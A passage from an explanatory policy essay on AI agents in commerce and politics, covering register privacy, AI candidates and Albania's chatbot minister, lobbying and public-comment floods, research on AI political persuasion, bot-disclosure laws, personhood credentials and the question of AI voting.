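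Goodman also warns that a president could press the FTC to deregister a company that had displeased the White House, and that the company's competitors would gain its customers. The FTC, which controls the register, became less independent when the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) upheld the president's power to dismiss its commissioners.

Emergencies still require fast action, so lawmakers could let the FTC suspend a provider immediately for, say, ten days, after which the suspension would lapse unless an independent judge extended it. If the FTC published its reasons, outsiders could see whether it treated similar providers alike. Lawmakers could also let the FTC suspend a single faulty product, so that it would not have to choose between suspending all of a provider's agents and doing nothing.

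### Who could see what people buy?

Querying a live register at every sale would show its operator which agent was shopping, where and when. If the entry also named the user, 10 million daily checks would give the government a detailed record of how people spend their money. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues website certificates, stopped answering live status queries in 2025, partly because each one could reveal which site a person was visiting.

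Downloaded lists avoid this problem at the register but not at the shops. If an agent shows the same number everywhere, shops can compare records and track its user from a pharmacy to a bookseller. Cryptographers have developed credentials that prove a single fact, such as "registered and allowed to spend $540", without revealing a fixed number. These make tracking harder, but also make it harder for a shop to recognise an agent that cheated it last month. An investigator with a court order would still need some way to recover the name.

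The draft would bar providers from selling the data or using it for advertising, and existing privacy laws would still apply. Users could also tell the agent to delete its records. This would protect someone who made a private purchase, but it would let a dishonest user erase the provider's record before a dispute, which is one reason for the shop to keep its own signed copy.

People can still buy a book or a pregnancy test with cash without giving their name. If agents come to do most shopping and every agent needs a traceable credential, that option could largely disappear without anyone deciding to abolish it. Friedman feared something similar when he associated registration with a society of identity cards. Lawmakers could exempt small purchases from the credential check, as long as the limit applied to an agent's total spending. But enforcing that limit means adding up the agent's purchases,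 which again requires a way to link them.

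## Should AI agents be admitted to politics and public debate?

Politics also has entry requirements, and most of them test membership rather than competence. To vote in an American federal election, a person must be an adult citizen and, in every state except North Dakota, must register first. Voters don't have to show that they understand the issues. Some states once required literacy tests, which officials used largely to keep Black citizens from voting, and Congress had permanently banned them by 1975. Eligibility for office also depends mainly on age, citizenship and residence.

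Other rules control where political money and influence come from. Foreigners without permanent residence in the United States may not donate to candidates there, and federal campaigns must name anyone who gives more than $200. Many paid lobbyists must register, as must people who do political work for a foreign government. Like Friedman's list of taxi drivers, these registers only make people traceable.

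Companies are a useful comparison for AI agents. They may trade everywhere, publish their opinions and hire lobbyists, but very few places let them vote. The exceptions include the City of London, where businesses appoint voters according to the size of their workforce, and a few towns in Delaware. In Newark, Delaware, one property manager voted 31 times in a 2018 referendum, once for each company he controlled, and the state then ended company voting there. If AI agents could vote, an operator who can copy an agent could do the same on a much larger scale.

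| Activity in the United States | A company | An AI agent and its responsible person |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Only in a few local elections | The agent cannot vote |
| Holding public office | No | The agent cannot hold office, but an official may follow its advice |
| Giving money to federal candidates | No, though it may pay for its own campaigning | The owner's limits apply |
| Lobbying Congress | Must register if it employs lobbyists above certain limits | The agent is not a lobbyist, and its operator's duty is unclear |
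| Commenting on proposed federal rules | Yes | No general ban on comments that AI writes |
| Posting online | Yes, if the platform allows it | In California, the user must sometimes disclose the bot |

### Candidates and a minister

In 2024 Victor Miller tried to run for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, with a chatbot called VIC, and promised to let it make the decisions. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a qualified voter could stand. Officials put Miller on the ballot instead of the chatbot, and he won about 3% of the vote. In Britain's general election that year, the businessman Steve Endacott received 179 votes in Brighton, where he stood with an AI persona that collected policy ideas from residents.

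Eligibility rules kept both chatbots out of office, but the rules would not have stopped either man from obeying a chatbot if he had won. The law controls who holds an office and mostly leaves that person free to choose their advisers. Voters can still remove an official who relies on bad advice, whether it comes from software or a person.

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a chatbot called Diella the title of minister and responsibility for public procurement. The country's National Agency for Information Society built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella, so a human was still legally responsible for the ministry.

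Rama presented Diella as a way to fight corruption. A year later, prosecutors were investigating alleged bid-rigging by the agency that built it, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, called the chatbot a smokescreen for the misuse of public money. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported that Rama defended Diella at the United Nations that September as a way to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable.

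The investigation shows why the people behind a system like Diella need as much scrutiny as the system itself, although it does not show that Diella made a corrupt decision. Whoever controls the system's instructions and data can influence who wins a contract, and Parliament cannot usefully question a chatbot about that influence.

### Lobbying without a lobbyist

The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act covers individuals who are paid to lobby, contact officials more than once and spend at least a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying. Software is not an individual, so an AI agent that emails congressional offices all day does not have to register.

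The agent's operator may not have to register either. Read literally, the Act makes an organisation register only if it employs a lobbyist, and a company whose agent made every contact could argue that it employed none. A court might reject that argument by treating the agent's emails as the work of the employee who set it up. A human lobbyist could also use agents to contact more offices in less time, and so fall below the one-fifth limit. Congress could fix both problems by basing registration on contacts or spending instead of hours.

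The Foreign Agents Registration Act leaves a smaller gap, because it applies to companies as well as individuals. A firm that ran AI agents to influence American politics for a foreign government would generally have to register with the Justice Department.

### Floods of comments

Federal agencies must let "interested persons" comment on most proposed rules, and must consider the relevant points they raise. Agencies don't have to check who is commenting. In 2017, years before ChatGPT existed, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal its net neutrality rules. Nextgov/FCW's *Spamming democracy* (2023) reports that over 8.5 million came from a campaign led by broadband companies, often under the names of real people who knew nothing about it. A student who supported the rules submitted another 7 million under invented names. Together,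 the campaign and the student produced about 70% of the comments.

AI makes such comments harder to spot because it can word each one differently. In June 2025 the air pollution agency for the Los Angeles area voted 7–5 against fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The agency usually gets a handful of comments on an item.

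Planning Magazine reports that staff contacted about 175 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them said they had not sent a comment. That is good evidence that some comments were falsely attributed, but five replies are too few to estimate how many. It is also unclear how the campaign used AI, and the board had other reasons to hesitate, including a federal prosecutor's threat to sue.

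A similar dispute broke out in Washington State in February 2026 over an income tax on millionaires. More than 100,000 people appeared to register opposition through an online form that did not seem to verify their details, according to The Spokesman-Review. The House Finance Committee chair reported potentially tens of thousands of fraudulent or duplicate entries (Washington State House Democrats, *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire’s Tax*, 2026). The names included dozens of leaders of unions that supported the tax (Wilson, *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*, 2026). Republicans called the claim that bots were responsible false and insulting (Skagit Republicans, *Democrat income tax sets another WA state record for most unpopular bill*). Both sides could be partly right, because many real opponents might remain if officials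 removed the false entries.

In both states, the evidence of impersonation is stronger than the evidence of AI use. A ban on AI-written comments would not cover a form letter sent in a stranger's name, but it would penalise someone who used a chatbot because they write English poorly or have a disability.

Officials could not reliably enforce such a ban. In 2026 the US Internal Revenue Service told the Government Accountability Office that it had no means of identifying comments written with AI, and that it must consider every unique comment, whether a person or an AI wrote it. One proposal on digital assets drew 44,821 comments, and spending two minutes reading each would take almost 1,500 hours.

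The *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted each electronic comment. It would let agencies publish one example of a mass comment with a count of the copies. A person who pasted in a chatbot's text would pass the check, but software that submitted comments by itself might not. The bill would also require each agency to set a policy on considering comments written mostly by AI.

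The best protection against a flood of comments is to weigh the arguments in them rather than count them as votes. Twenty thousand versions of one good argument should then count no more than one. This is harder for an elected board, whose members reasonably want to know how many constituents object.

### Who is spending the money?

When an AI agent makes a political donation, the money belongs to its owner. Federal law forbids giving in another person's name, so an owner with ten agents still has one contribution limit.

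Companies may not give directly to federal candidates, but in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) the Supreme Court let them spend unlimited amounts on campaigning that they do not coordinate with a candidate. An AI-run company of the kind Delaware has drafted could presumably do the same, if its statement of purpose allowed it. The agent might then choose which candidates to support, while the public record named only the company.

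US law bars foreign nationals from taking part in an American company's decisions about election spending. The ban was written for human decision-makers and does not clearly cover a company that lets a foreign developer's model make those decisions. A sensible rule would require disclosing the person who controls the agent and the money, and keeping a record of the agent's instructions.

### How far can AI change political views?

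Researchers have tested whether chatbots can sway voters mostly through online conversations with paid participants. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans discussed the candidates with a chatbot that argued for one of them. The chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). Similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles moved opposing voters by about 10 points. About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

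Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The changes that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Chatbots can also be more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved them 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to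 £1,000.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were poor at noticing false claims, which persuaded them about as well as true ones.

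Among the participants the researchers reached 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Persuading people to act may require a different approach from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that talking to AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

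Other studies suggest limits to AI persuasion. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages and interactive conversations were not clearly more persuasive than a generic AI message. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was worse at correcting economic misconceptions when people thought it was biased.

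All this is strong evidence that AI can persuade people who agree to a conversation, but much weaker evidence about elections, where most people ignore political messages and hear from both sides. Still, AI greatly reduces the labour needed to try to persuade voters. A million 14-minute conversations would occupy about 117 canvassers full-time for a year, each talking to one person at a time, whereas software could hold thousands of conversations at once.

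### Making the machine declare itself

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, bans using a bot to deceive people in the state online about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. The person using the bot is responsible for complying, and is not liable under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* if they clearly disclose the bot. Online platforms are exempt, according to Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019).

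The law is narrow because it requires an intent to mislead people about both the content of the message and the bot's identity, so a bot that posted accurate arguments under a human name might fall outside it. It covers votes in elections but not comments to a regulator, so it would probably not have applied to the campaign against the furnace fees. The law review article *I Smell a Bot* points out that the definition of a bot, an account whose posts are all or substantially all automated, allows for some human control. A 2025 California bill, AB 410, proposed an additional duty for people whose bots communicate autonomously.

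In the European Union, the duty to disclose AI falls first on the developer. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing directly with one, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The guidelines cover bots on social networks, William Fry reports. Under the draft guidelines that Conventus Law describes, an agent that cannot reliably detect whether it will interact with a person must identify itself as AI wherever such contact is reasonably foreseeable. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

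Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform people about a matter of public interest must label it, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-drafted article without a label if an editor has checked it and the paper takes responsibility for it. The draft guidelines defined public interest broadly, to include health, the environment and consumer protection, according to Greenberg Traurig (2026).

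Critics object that disclosure rules compel speech and could discourage anonymous speakers. The US Supreme Court has protected anonymous political speech, striking down an Ohio ban on unsigned campaign leaflets in 1995. Supporters can reply that a bot label need not reveal anyone's name, and that California's rule applies only to deception. A broader American law would be easier to challenge, especially if it covered satire or posts people wrote with AI's help.

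A label may not make an argument less persuasive. The participants in the American, Canadian and Polish experiments knew they were talking to AI, and many still changed their minds. A label does more to stop an operator from making one opinion look like a thousand people's, but only if the operator obeys the law.

### Letting people prove they are human

Personhood credentials approach the problem from the other side. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed that people should be able to show a website that they are human without giving their names. Unlike an agent's credential, this one would hide the holder's identity. It could work as follows:

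1. A person proves to an issuer, such as a government office, that they are real and do not already have one of its credentials.
2. The issuer puts a credential on the person's phone.
3. When a website asks for proof, the phone uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that the credential is valid without revealing which one it is.
4. The website receives a code that stays the same whenever this person returns, but other websites receive different codes.

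The website can then allow one account per person, and two websites cannot use the codes to match their records. *Personhood Credentials*, a 2025 study of how to design such systems, describes iris scans as one way for an issuer to check that each person is unique.

The credential does not show that its holder wrote a post, since people could lend or sell their credentials or paste in text from a chatbot. But requiring one would make a flood of comments more expensive. New York's attorney general found that the broadband companies spent $4.2 million on their 8.5 million comments, or about 50 cents each. If each comment had required a different person's credential, rented for $5, the rentals alone would have cost $42.5 million.

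The most serious objection is that some people would be excluded. The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people have no official identification, and others have no smartphone. If issuers wrongly refused even 0.3% of applicants, they would shut out 3,000 people in every million. Supporters answer that several issuers could accept different kinds of proof, and that websites could offer another way to join. But each extra route gives an impostor another chance, and someone who joins through four issuers may get four accounts.

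The system's privacy depends on who runs it. Cryptography can stop a website from learning a user's name, but the issuer may still know who holds a credential, and a government could order it to keep records or cancel a dissident's credential. Websites might also start asking for proof of personhood where it isn't needed, such as to read the news. A law could limit these demands and require issuers to delete biometric data, but people under repressive governments would have little reason to trust such a law.

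For public comments, an optional credential seems better than a compulsory one. An agency could report that 4,000 verified people and 16,000 unverified senders opposed a rule, and still read every distinct argument. The agency would get a better idea of public opinion, and nobody would lose the right to be heard.

### Would a right to trade lead to a right to vote?

The history of companies gives some reason to expect that AI agents admitted to markets will also make political claims. Companies gained legal personality mainly for business, but American courts later recognised their right to political speech, including in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), which let companies spend money on referendums. An agent that owned property through a company and paid taxes could prompt the old demand that taxpayers be represented. Several towns in Maryland already let foreign residents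 vote in local elections, partly because these residents live under the town's laws and pay for its services.

A different argument would apply if AI systems came to have interests of their own, for example if they could suffer. A legislature would then be making rules for beings whose welfare mattered, and human voters might ignore that welfare.

The same history also supports the opposite prediction, because economic rights do not lead automatically to political ones. Companies have had legal personality for centuries and still vote almost nowhere. Children and foreign workers can own property and pay taxes without voting in national elections. Goldstein and Salib's case for giving AI systems basic rights does not depend on giving them the vote. Laws can also protect those who cannot vote, as they do for children and animals.

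The strongest reason to refuse AI agents the vote is that they can be copied. One person, one vote depends on being able to count people, and the furniture company with 6,000 running processes could start 6,000 more the night before an election. Even if each process had sincere opinions, the company would have chosen the model and written its instructions, so it would in practice control their votes.

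Political influence through companies is a more immediate concern than giving software the vote. A statute could specify that registration gives an agent no right to vote, hold office or make political donations. Speech would be harder to settle, because an owner who posts through an agent can claim their own right to speak, and *Citizens United* would still protect spending by the company that owns the agent.
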